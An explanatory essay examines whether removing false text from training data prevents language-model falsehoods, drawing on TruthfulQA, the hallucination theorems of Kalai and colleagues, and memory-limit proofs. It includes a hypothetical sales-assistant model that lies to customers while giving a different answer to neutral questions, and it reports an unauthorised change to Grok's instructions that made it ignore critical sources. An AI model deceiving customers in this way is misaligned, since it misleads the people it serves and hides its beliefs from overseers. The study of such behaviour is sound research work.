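# Does removing false content from training data stop language models from producing false statements?

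## What counts as a false output and how training could cause one

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on these models, and all of them sometimes produce false statements. Their training text also contains many false statements, since developers take much of it from the public internet. One proposed remedy is to remove the false content before training. How much that could help depends on the type of false statement and on which stage of training causes it.

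### The stages of training

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which covers a chatbot model from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. A token is a word or a piece of one. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually followed gets a higher probability next time. The algorithm makes this adjustment in the same way whether the text is true or false. The resulting model is called the base model.

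In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the base model on a much smaller set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person, a program or another model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Musk mentioned all three stages in a November 2026 progress note on Grok 4.8, an unreleased model. According to The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*, he wrote that pretraining was done, that the fine-tuning data had needed a lot of cleanup, and that the model was now in reinforcement learning.

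Data filtering, the removal of documents or passages before a model trains on them, is suited to the first two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. A pretraining corpus is too large for people to read, so developers filter it with keyword rules and automatic classifiers. A fine-tuning set is small enough for people to check a good part of it by hand. Reinforcement learning leaves much less to filter because the model produces the answers it learns from. Developers can choose the questions, but whether a false answer becomes more likely depends on the score it gets.

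### Four kinds of false or misleading output

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training distribution. The model makes the false statement because it appears in the training text. For example, when they asked the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

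A hallucination is a plausible false statement that no text taught the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and asked for an answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Presumably no web page claims any of the three. (Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood, copied ones included. The narrower sense is more useful for asking about data, since one cannot delete a sentence that was never in the corpus.)

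A lie, in this sense, is a statement that contradicts the model's own measured belief. Suppose a shop uses a model as a sales assistant. When a tester asks in neutral terms how long a laptop's battery lasts, the model always answers six hours, but when a customer asks, it answers ten. The answer to the customer is a lie even if the battery happens to last ten hours.

The same assistant might instead mislead the customer by saying, truthfully, that no buyer has ever complained about the battery, when the laptop went on sale only that morning. Both this statement and the lie about the ten hours count as "deception", which here means any output that tends to produce a false belief in the reader and that training or the situation rewards.

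The definition of a lie requires some way to determine what a model believes. Here, a model's belief means whatever it represents as true according to one of three measurements: its answers to neutral questions, the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or its internal activity while it processes a statement. This definition implies nothing about consciousness. In 2021, Lin and colleagues thought it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues cited work showing that a model's answers to questions and its internal activations can both indicate whether a statement is accurate and how uncertain the model is. How well these measurements work is a separate question, but without one of them nobody can tell a lie from a mistake, because the battery claim reads the same in both cases. Sometimes a model has no belief to contradict.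 For example, a model that gives three different birthdays in three attempts seems to have no settled answer.

### The case for removing false text

The argument for removal starts from what pretraining rewards. Suppose that in some corpus the words "if you break a mirror, you will get" continue with "seven years of bad luck" 70% of the time and with "broken glass" the other 30%. Pretraining minimises the average of −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability that the model gave to the continuation x that really occurred. If x occurs with frequency p(x), this average is

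−Σ p(x) log q(x),

and it is smallest when q equals p. So the best possible predictor of this corpus gives the superstition a probability of 0.7. A model that gave "broken glass" 0.9 would be closer to the truth and would do worse in training: its average loss would be about 1.64 (in natural logarithms) against 0.61 for the model that matches the corpus. Delete the superstition, and the same training drives its probability towards zero.

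On this view, a model that produces a falsehood is doing what it was trained to do, and a bigger model with more computing power will only fit the falsehood more closely. Later training can suppress the false answer but has to work against what pretraining rewarded, whereas removing the false text takes away that reward. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained on error-free text would still make errors, but even they expect more errors from real text, which contains mistakes and half-truths.

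The mirror example leaves out context. A real model predicts the next words from all the text before them, and the web contains both physics pages and folklore pages. A model that fits both will continue each in its own style, so it won't necessarily repeat a falsehood from the corpus every time someone asks a question. How often it does has to be measured.

### TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA to measure whether language models answer questions truthfully. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, and each is written to elicit a false answer that some people would give. They tested an initial set on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. They judged whether each answer was literally true. An answer such as "No comment"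 counted as true because it asserts nothing false, so they also judged whether answers were informative.

A human participant with access to the internet gave 94% true answers. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, reached 58%. More surprising was the effect of size. In most tasks of the time larger models did better, but here the largest models in a family were generally the least truthful. These are the GPT-3 results of Lin and colleagues:

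| GPT-3 version | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, truthful prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

The last column helps explain the first. The larger models gave at least as many true and informative answers as the smaller ones, but the smallest model got much of its score from answers that were vague or beside the point (asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered "You smash a mirror"). The share of answers that were informative but false, found by subtracting the last column from the second, grew with model size from about 59% to about 79%. The truthful prompt similarly raised the score mostly by making the model's answers less committal.

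GPT-3 may have failed these questions for some reason other than copying falsehoods, since Lin and colleagues selected over half of them because GPT-3 got them wrong. As a control, they changed one to three words of a question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. The GPT-Neo/J models, which played no part in the selection, also got worse with size on the original questions. These results make imitation the likeliest explanation for much of the result, though Lin and colleagues grant that some other weakness, related to the meaning of the questions, is hard to exclude. The study supports the premise that models copy falsehoods, but it doesn't show what a cleaned corpus would do, because Lin and colleagues didn't change any training data.

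Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, provided an early hint about the effect of cleaning. Its developers had filtered its pretraining data more heavily for high-quality, scientific sources, and Lin and colleagues report in an appendix that truthfulness rose with size again among the largest Gopher models. But the same happened with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human preferences, and with an Anthropic model trained to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for honesty. The filtering may therefore have contributed little to Gopher's improvement.

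The finding about size has not lasted. *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that the highest scores now often go to the most capable models, and that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. It attributes part of this to later training, since base models score well below chat models of similar general ability. But scores now seem to rise with size even among base models, which counts against the simple version of the copying argument. Larger models may be better at recognising that a quiz question calls for the correct answer. Developers may also be filtering their training data better, or that data may include the benchmark's questions and answers. The paper says it is unclear whether the rise holds for the original task, in which a model writes out a full answer.

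There is also some doubt about what the scores measure. Most people now use a multiple-choice version, whose wrong options are often paraphrases of one another. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, had Google's Gemini sort the options without seeing the question, picked from what was left by a fixed rule, and got two-thirds right. The makers responded with a version that offers one true and one false option. Nearly all models did better on it than on the old one, which suggests that they had not been exploiting the paraphrases. But the style of the answers in the new version still helps identify the true one. *Judging by the cover* describes a simple classifier that uses six features of style, without seeing the question, to pick out true answers 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Negation is the most useful feature, which makes sense because the right answer to a question about a superstition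 is often that nothing happens. In the discussion of Turner's critique, *Gaming TruthfulQA*, one of the makers concedes that the benchmark contains mistakes and that they would do various things differently in 2025. A high score today is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped repeating misconceptions. This objection applies less to the GPT-3 results above, because those models wrote full sentences, which Lin and colleagues graded by hand.

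### Musk's plan to correct the corpus

In a June 2025 post on X, quoted by Axios, Musk wrote that xAI would use Grok 3.5, which might be called Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and would then retrain on the result. His argument for removing errors was that there is "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data."

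The plan goes further than filtering because it also adds text, and it uses a model trained on the uncorrected corpus to make the corrections. If Grok has learned a misconception, it will tend to leave it in place or add it to text that didn't contain it. The plan also depends on who decides what an error is. *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, published by The Decoder, reports that Musk asked X users to contribute "divisive facts" for the new training. It also reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's standing instructions so that it ignored sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI said the change was unauthorised and reversed it.

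It is unclear whether xAI carried out the plan. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a new model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). It also did not disclose the training datasets, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. Late in 2025, xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). It argued in part that naming sources "beyond the Internet writ large" would reveal trade secrets (Goodwin, 2026).

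The fullest public description of the training data is SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), written for the European market. It was first issued in July 2026 and updated in August, after the company had changed its name to SpacexAI. In both versions, the primary source is publicly available material from the internet, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". The company also uses text generated by its own models, but according to the August version this is for targeted training, for instance in languages and domains where data is scarce. Neither version mentions a rewritten or error-corrected corpus.

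That description fits badly with a model retrained on a rewritten corpus, though the form is short and "quality" could cover almost anything. Musk's later remarks also suggest something other than a rewritten corpus. In August 2026 he told SpaceX staff that Grok would train on the company's internal data, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026), and the cleanup he mentioned in November concerned fine-tuning data. At that point Grok 4.8 was unreleased and he said Grok 5 was two or three months away, as IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. xAI probably has not done what he announced, at least for any released model, but nobody outside the company can be sure. Even if xAI completed the rewrite, outsiders would learn little from it unless the company also trained the same model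 on the original text and published the comparison.

The evidence on removal therefore has to come from proofs, controlled experiments and the behaviour of models whose developers have disclosed more. It needs to show whether removing false text stops a model from copying falsehoods, whether it stops the model from inventing them when it has no fact to go on, and whether it stops lies, in which the model's statement departs from a measured belief that may be accurate.

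## Proofs that error-free text still leaves a model making errors

Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical proof that a language model trained on error-free text still makes errors. The proof therefore covers even perfect data filtering. In this setting every false statement is a hallucination, because the model cannot have learned it from the text.

The proof can't cover all models, because a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites passages from an error-free corpus. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider calibrated models, meaning models whose probabilities match how often things occur in the text. They argue that pretraining tends to produce such models.

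### From writing answers to judging them

The proof by Kalai and colleagues relates the errors a model makes when writing text to the errors it would make when deciding whether a given string is valid, a simpler task they call Is-It-Valid. Researchers have studied classification tasks like this for decades and know a good deal about what causes errors in them. If a model's probabilities are a poor guide to which strings are valid, the model will write many invalid ones.

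A question about someone's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and "I don't know" is also a valid answer. Suppose the corpus is a sample from a larger source, such as the whole web, and that this source always gives the correct date. The corpus contains the birthdays for 80% of the questions and no clue to the other 20%. After pretraining, the base model recalls every birthday in the corpus. For the missing ones, it gives each date a probability of 1/365, the best prediction it can make.

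Half of the Is-It-Valid test consists of correct answers from the source, and the other half of wrong answers picked at random. The model can be used as a classifier with a rule that accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/364 (one divided by the number of wrong answers) and rejects it otherwise. For people in the corpus, the rule makes no mistakes. For people not in the corpus, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the rule rejects them all, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies 20% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, or 10% of the whole test.

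For any base model and any error-free source of training text, Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The terms have the following meanings:

- err is the probability that the model's output is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the rule misjudges, here 10%.
- |V| is the number of valid outputs and |E| the number of possible errors. Where there are many questions, the theorem uses the largest number of valid answers to any question and the smallest number of wrong ones. For birthdays the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.5%.
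- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all answers above the threshold and the total that the source gives to the same answers. Here both totals are 80%, so δ is zero.

The model must therefore be wrong at least 20% − 0.5% = 19.5% of the time. Its actual error rate is 19.9%, because it guesses a missing birthday correctly once in 365 attempts.

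The proof treats answers above and below the threshold separately. The rule wrongly accepts any error above the threshold, and the model produces each such error with a probability of more than 1/|E|. All the errors together make up half of the test in equal shares, so each one makes up only 1/(2|E|) of it. Errors above the threshold are therefore at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test.

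The rule's mistakes below the threshold are valid answers that it rejects. Twice their share of the test equals the total probability that the source gives to answers below the threshold. The model must give these answers the same total probability, to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can go to valid answers, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to errors. Adding the results for answers above and below the threshold gives the bound.

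The errors come from fitting a probability distribution to text that doesn't determine which answers are right. The argument applies to any model architecture, whether or not the model writes one word at a time.

### Why pretraining leads to calibration

The bound is useless when δ is large, so the argument depends on pretraining making δ small. Suppose the source gives the answers above the threshold a total probability of 80%, but the model gives them 90%. Scaling these probabilities down slightly, and the others up to compensate, would reduce the training loss (the average of −log q(x) from the mirror example). Kalai and colleagues show that the loss changes under this scaling at a rate of exactly δ. So as long as δ isn't zero, a simple rescaling would reduce the loss, and a sufficiently flexible model should learn to make it.

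This is a weak form of calibration. Even a model that gives every possible string the same probability satisfies it, without having learned anything.

GPT-4 provides some evidence that real base models are calibrated. Before reinforcement learning, its probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, and afterwards they matched less well. But choosing among four options differs from generating text, as Kalai and Vempala (2024) note about these results in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. A more direct check would be to sample text from the model and from its training data, and compare how often text from each source is above the threshold.

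### Models that avoid the bound

Some variations on the birthday model show how much depends on calibration. Each model in this table recalls all the birthdays in the corpus, and they differ only in what they answer about the missing ones:

| Answer about a missing birthday | Actual error rate | 2·err_iiv | δ | Error rate guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any date, with equal probability | 19.9% | 20% | 0% | 19.5% |
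| One arbitrary date, with certainty | 19.9% | 20% | 19.9% | None |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 20% | 20% | None |

The model that abstains and the model that always settles on one date are about equally miscalibrated, but only the one that abstains avoids errors. In this example, a model has to give up calibration to stop making errors, but that alone isn't enough. A model that writes birthday statements without being asked a question, and only recites the corpus, also gives up calibration to avoid errors. All its statements concern people in the corpus, compared with 80% of the statements in the source, so its δ is 20% and the bound no longer implies any errors.

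Kalai and colleagues accordingly reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They describe a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which answers what it can from these and otherwise replies "I don't know". In a post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues likewise write that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain. Their theorem applies to base models, and later training can make a model less calibrated and more accurate at the same time. (Why so many models still guess after later training has to do with how developers score their answers.)

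The theorem doesn't concern lies either, since a calibrated model that guesses a missing birthday has no settled belief to contradict. Kalai and Vempala suggest that similar bounds apply to lying, but by "lie" they mean a statement that contradicts the training data, not the model's own belief.

### Facts that appear only once

The 20% in the birthday example was an assumption. Nobody can look up how much is missing from a real corpus, but the amount can be estimated from the corpus itself. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be new as the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once.

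Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it. If we remove one statement at random, the chance that the remaining 999 don't cover that person is 200 in 1,000, because this happens only if the statement was one of the 200. A new statement from the same source is in almost the same situation, except that it is compared with 1,000 statements instead of 999. So about 20% of new birthday statements should concern people whose birthdays aren't in the corpus.

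A calibrated model will mention such people about as often as the source does, but it has to guess their birthdays, and nearly all of these guesses are wrong. Its error rate on birthdays is therefore roughly the share of birthday statements that occur once, or 20%.

This share is a percentage of statements, not people. If the corpus stated the birthdays of 1,000 people, 200 of them once and the other 800 ten times each, it would contain 8,200 birthday statements. The share would be 200/8,200, or 2.4%, although those 200 are 20% of the people. Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one expects errors on at least 20% of birthday facts, which is easy to misread as a percentage of people.

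In the proof, the model makes errors on facts missing from the training data, not on those that appear once. It can memorise every fact that appears once, though a real model may not have room to do so. The number of these facts matters because it indicates how many others are missing. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by copying every rare document ten times. Fewer facts would appear once, but the missing facts would still be missing, and the estimate of their number would no longer be valid because it requires independent samples.

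For facts with no pattern, where each right answer is random and independent of the others, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here sr is the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer, N is the number of examples, and |E| is again the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With N = 1,000, the third term alone is about 2.4, so the bound guarantees nothing and the example above only illustrates the idea. With 100 million birthday statements and the same 20% share, a calibrated model would have to be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that this bound is close to the best possible, by showing that a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the rest has an error rate of at most about sr.

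Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result, for models that write without a prompt and can't say "I don't know". One of their examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews were good. "Sandwich" is a good suggestion after "tuna" on a phone keyboard, but if a model uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences like this one, most of them will be false. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of posts about people's lunches appear only once in the training data. If so, about half of the sentences a calibrated model generates about lunches would be false.

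The bound does not apply to some other types of fact. The titles of research articles usually appear many times, in other articles and on their authors' web pages, so few are missing from the training data. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn from examples. Kalai and Vempala conclude that pretraining gives no statistical reason for errors of either type. Models do invent article titles, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. Many other facts are intermediate cases, because the text gives partial clues to them. For example, a person's name may be a clue to their nationality. A model will do better than chance on the Is-It-Valid test for these facts, so the bound will be lower than for birthdays.

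More text should reduce the share of items that occur exactly once, but it may not bring that share close to zero. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers put effort into removing duplicates. They also note that when a few items are very common and most are rare, the share that occurs exactly once often stays constant as the dataset grows.

Removing false text doesn't supply missing facts, and it may leave more of them missing, because a filter also deletes any true statements in the text it removes. The other half of Musk's plan, "adding missing information", is closer to what the theorem implies is needed. But a model trained on the original corpus can't supply facts that were never in it, so the missing birthdays would have to come from another source.

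### Errors that more facts would not prevent

Some errors persist even when the text contains everything the model needs. Kalai and colleagues apply the same comparison with classification to models poorly suited to their task. If no setting of a model's parameters gives a good Is-It-Valid classifier, the model will make errors whatever its training data. Their example is a trigram model, a simple language model that predicts each word from the two words before it. The model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Its prediction depends only on the words "out of", which are the same in both sentences, so it must be wrong at least half the time. This proof doesn't require the model to be calibrated.

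Modern models look at far more context but still have limitations. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three each time. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the difference lies in how they process the question, and cleaner text would not have helped DeepSeek-V3.

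Some questions also have answers that are too hard to compute. A model trained on every cryptography textbook may still be unable to decrypt a well-encrypted message. A correct answer exists, and "I don't know" would also be valid, but if the model tries to give the decrypted message, it will almost certainly be wrong.

### Writing new statements without calibration

The table above suggests that giving up calibration doesn't protect a model that still guesses. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) prove this more generally in the setting of Kalai and Vempala. They define a model's "innovation" as the total probability it gives to statements not in its training data. A calibrated model must innovate if enough facts are missing from its training data. But any model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

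One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds rests on fairly weak assumptions but becomes uninformative when the corpus is very large, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. They could rule this out only by adding another assumption. Das and Srivastava show, without that assumption, that more text alone will not stop a model from hallucinating as long as it gives substantial probability to new statements.

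Their result depends on the strong assumption that true statements are rare among all possible statements and that, given the corpus, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a calculator can produce any number of new statements without error. "True" here means only that the source of the corpus might contain the statement, so for a corpus sampled from Wikipedia, a correct statement that Wikipedia never makes would count as a hallucination. The result therefore applies best to arbitrary facts, where a model trained on clean text can avoid errors only by repeating what it has read or abstaining.

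### Validity and breadth

A separate line of work reaches a similar conclusion without using probabilities. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) treat a language as a set of valid strings. An adversary chooses one language from a list that the learner knows and reveals its strings one at a time, eventually showing them all. The learner never sees an invalid string, and nobody corrects its mistakes. After each example, it tries to produce a valid string that the adversary hasn't shown yet. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is valid and new.

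Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every countable list of languages, even an infinite one, some learner can eventually stop making errors from valid examples alone. By contrast, E. M. Gold had shown in 1967 that for many lists no learner can work out which language it is seeing. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) explain in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* that if the list is finite, a learner can stop making errors after a fixed number of distinct examples. There is no such general guarantee for infinite lists.

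The learner avoids errors by giving up breadth, the range of valid strings it can produce. For example, one language on the list could contain all whole numbers. For each number n, another could contain all the even numbers but only the odd numbers up to n. A learner that produces only new even numbers is always right, whichever language the adversary chose. But it never produces an odd number, even if all of them are valid.

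Suppose a learner tries to cover the odd numbers too. The adversary shows it even numbers and the odd numbers up to 9. If the language has no odd numbers above 9, producing one is an error, so the learner must eventually stop. The adversary then shows it 11 and continues as if the language had no odd numbers above 11, until the learner stops producing those too. If the adversary repeats this forever, it will show every whole number, so all the odd numbers were valid, yet the learner kept excluding most of them. No learner can guarantee, for every language on this list, that it will eventually stop making errors and still cover the whole language.

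Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method also gives up breadth, and they asked whether every method must. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas took up the question in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) reports that it has been answered for a large family of language models. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

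A chatbot with less breadth might decline questions about obscure people, or state only what many pages confirm. These theorems don't establish how much breadth a real model would have to give up. They concern infinite languages and an adversary that presents examples in the worst possible order, whereas no adversary orders web text, and a developer can add facts that the model lacks.

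## Proofs about models too small to store every fact

The birthday model in the last section recalled every birthday in its corpus and made errors only on birthdays missing from it. A model with limited memory can also misstate a fact that its training text stated correctly. The Bloom filter, a much simpler program, shows how this happens.

### The Bloom filter

A Bloom filter is a compact data structure for checking whether an item has been stored before. It keeps a row of bits, all initially zero, instead of the items themselves. To store an item, the program runs it through several hash functions, which are formulas that turn any text into arbitrary-looking positions in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To check an item, the program computes its positions again and returns yes if all of those bits are one. The check always returns yes for a stored item and usually returns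 no for a new one, but it wrongly returns yes for a new item if other items happen to have set all of its bits.

If stored items are a tiny share of all possible items, a filter that wrongly accepts a share ε of new items needs at least log2(1/ε) bits per stored item. At that minimum, a filter with 4 bits per stored item wrongly accepts about 6% of new items, and one with 10 bits accepts about 0.1%. Bloom's design needs somewhat more bits to reach the same error rates.

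A counting argument explains the formula. Suppose the filter stores 10,000 numbers out of 10 trillion possible ones. An exact record would take about 31 bits per number. A filter that accepts 0.1% of the others narrows the 10 trillion down to about 10 billion, and identifying the right 10,000 among those would take about 21 more bits per number. The filter must therefore store the remaining 10 bits per number. That is about a third of the memory an exact record needs, but the filter accepts about a million wrong numbers for every right one.

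### How much memory it takes to recognise facts

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) treats a language model as a filter of this kind. It assumes a large collection of plausible claims, a small random selection of which are facts. The model is trained on every fact, then gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the claim is a fact.

Some of these assumptions make the model's task easier. The training data contain no errors, no fact is missing, and anything the model hasn't seen counts as false (a "closed world"). The model would therefore be correct to give every unfamiliar claim a low score, which would serve the same purpose as "I don't know". With enough memory, it would make no errors. But the facts are also random, which makes the task harder because the model can't infer any of them from the others and has to memorise each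 one.

Guo and Li measure memory as the number of bits of information that the model's parameters contain about which claims are facts. Let μ_K be the distribution of the model's scores on facts and μ_N the distribution of its scores on non-facts. As the number of facts grows and their share of all claims shrinks towards zero, the memory needed per fact is at least

KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) log2(μ_K(x) / μ_N(x)),

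where the sum runs over the possible scores x. The bound uses whichever pair of distributions makes this sum smallest while keeping errors below a chosen level. Results of this type, which give the fewest bits that keep errors below some level, are known as rate-distortion theorems. Guo and Li also prove that the bound is achievable.

The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ. If facts and non-facts have the same distribution of scores, the divergence is zero and the model needs no memory. Non-facts vastly outnumber facts, so a claim gets a score drawn from μ_N if the memory holds no information about it. The chance that n such scores would look like scores drawn from μ_K is about 2^(−n·KL), so the memory needs n·KL bits to make the scores of n facts follow μ_K. For a filter that always accepts facts and accepts a share ε of non-facts,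 the sum is log2(1/ε), as before.

A model can also save memory by forgetting some facts. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, prove a simple version of this trade-off. If a model has R bits per fact and accepts a share α of the facts, the share of non-facts it accepts is at least

2^(−(R + h(α))/α), where h(α) = −α log2 α − (1−α) log2(1−α).

With 4 bits per fact, a model that accepts every fact must also accept at least 6% of non-facts. If it accepts 90% of the facts, the minimum falls to about 3%, and if it accepts half of them, to 0.1%. It reaches zero only if the model rejects every fact or has unlimited memory. (For a finite collection of claims, an exact record is enough, like the 31 bits per number above.)

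### Why the best strategy includes confident errors

A model with too little memory could therefore keep false claims rare by forgetting many facts. Guo and Li prove that a standard training loss instead favours remembering every fact and scoring some non-facts just as highly. The loss is −ln x when a fact gets the score x, and −ln(1−x) when a non-fact does. For a given amount of memory, only one arrangement of scores minimises this loss: every fact gets the same score, a share q of non-facts also gets that score, and all other non-facts get zero. With R bits of memory per fact, q is 2^(−R), or 1/16 for 4 bits.

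Suppose training gives equal weight to the average loss on facts and the average loss on non-facts. With 4 bits per fact, the best single score for all the statements the model accepts is 94%, and the two averages add up to 0.24. If the model instead uses its 4 bits to recognise only half of the facts, and accepts 0.1% of non-facts, it can't distinguish the forgotten facts from the non-facts it rejects, so it must give them all the same score. A score near zero would make the loss on the forgotten facts very large, while a high score would raise the loss on all the rejected non-facts. The best compromise is about one third, which gives a total loss of 0.96, four times as high as before.

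Once a model has the best arrangement, its developer can't remove the errors by making it reject claims below some score, because any threshold that accepts the facts also accepts the false claims with the same score. These errors aren't lies by the measures of belief introduced earlier, because the model is as confident in them as it is in facts.

The shared score depends on how much weight training gives to facts relative to false claims. If training drew claims at random from a collection in which one in a billion is a fact, the best shared score would be close to zero for facts and false claims alike. So the theorem explains why the model can't tell some falsehoods from facts, but its high confidence in those falsehoods comes partly from giving facts much more weight than their share of the collection.

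This setting also differs from real language models. The training data here includes non-facts labelled as false, whereas clean pretraining text has no such labels, and the model judges claims instead of writing them. The limit on filters applies to any rule for accepting or rejecting claims, including the one Kalai and colleagues use for their Is-It-Valid test. The result about confident errors is less general, because it depends on this loss and on training that finds the best solution.

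### Tests on random strings and book numbers

Real training might not find the best solution, so Guo and Li tested how close it comes. They first trained small transformers, the type of network that most language models use, on 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. These strings stood for facts, and other random strings stood for non-facts. The models had about 9,000, 15,000 and 33,000 parameters.

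Most non-facts got scores near zero, but some got high scores that overlapped with the facts' scores. The results matched the theorem less closely when training gave facts little weight, because both sets of scores then spread out. In a later run with a smaller collection of strings, the scores carried 1.81 bits of information per fact, compared with a minimum of 1.61 for the model's errors. At 1.61 bits, the best arrangement would give about a third of non-facts the same score as the facts. When Guo and Li increased the weight on facts, the models recognised facts more reliably but accepted many more non-facts. They therefore advise emphasising the rejection of non-facts more during training.

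They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, using LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. The facts were either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had real prefixes and valid check digits, so they looked right.

In all 12 runs, the scores carried 14% to 22% more information than the minimum, and the real ISBNs gave about the same result as the random numbers. In one ISBN run, the model stored about 3.4 bits per fact. Even if it had used those bits perfectly, about 9% of the false ISBNs would have had the same score as the real ones. These results are good evidence that ordinary training comes close to the theoretical optimum when a model learns to judge random claims. They don't show how many of a chatbot's errors come from limited storage.

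### How much a model can store

The small transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter. Guo and Li note that this agrees with an earlier measurement on random data by Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024). At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 trillion bits, or 0.2 bits for each token in a corpus of 10 trillion, which is too little to store the corpus word for word. But most tokens contain no new fact, so the facts might still fit.

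The number of parameters can also be a poor guide to how much a model stores. The added parameters in the Qwen runs held only 0.17 to 0.27 bits each, about a tenth of what those in the small transformers held. Guo and Li give two reasons why a large model might have little memory for random facts. Training methods that help a model generalise also make it less likely to memorise single examples, and the model learns grammar and other regularities before rare facts because they reduce the training loss more.

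Guo and Li cite a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues, who trained models on 400,000 invented personal profiles. For people who appeared four times in training, the largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was right only about 40% of the time. A model with 7.2 million parameters wrote fluent, grammatical text but got almost all of these people wrong. Guo and Li attribute such errors to limited capacity. But at 2 bits per parameter, the largest model had room for over 1,200 bits per profile, probably much more than a profile contained. Its errors may have been due more to how rarely each person appeared in training than to a lack of room.

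### Facts never seen and facts stored badly

A wrong answer about an obscure person could mean that the fact was missing from the training text, or that the model saw it and stored it badly. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate the two. In their model there are N questions, each with one of K possible answers chosen at random. A learner sees the answers to M of them, keeps B bits of information about those answers, and must then answer every question. They prove that its error rate is at least

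(M/N) · δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K).

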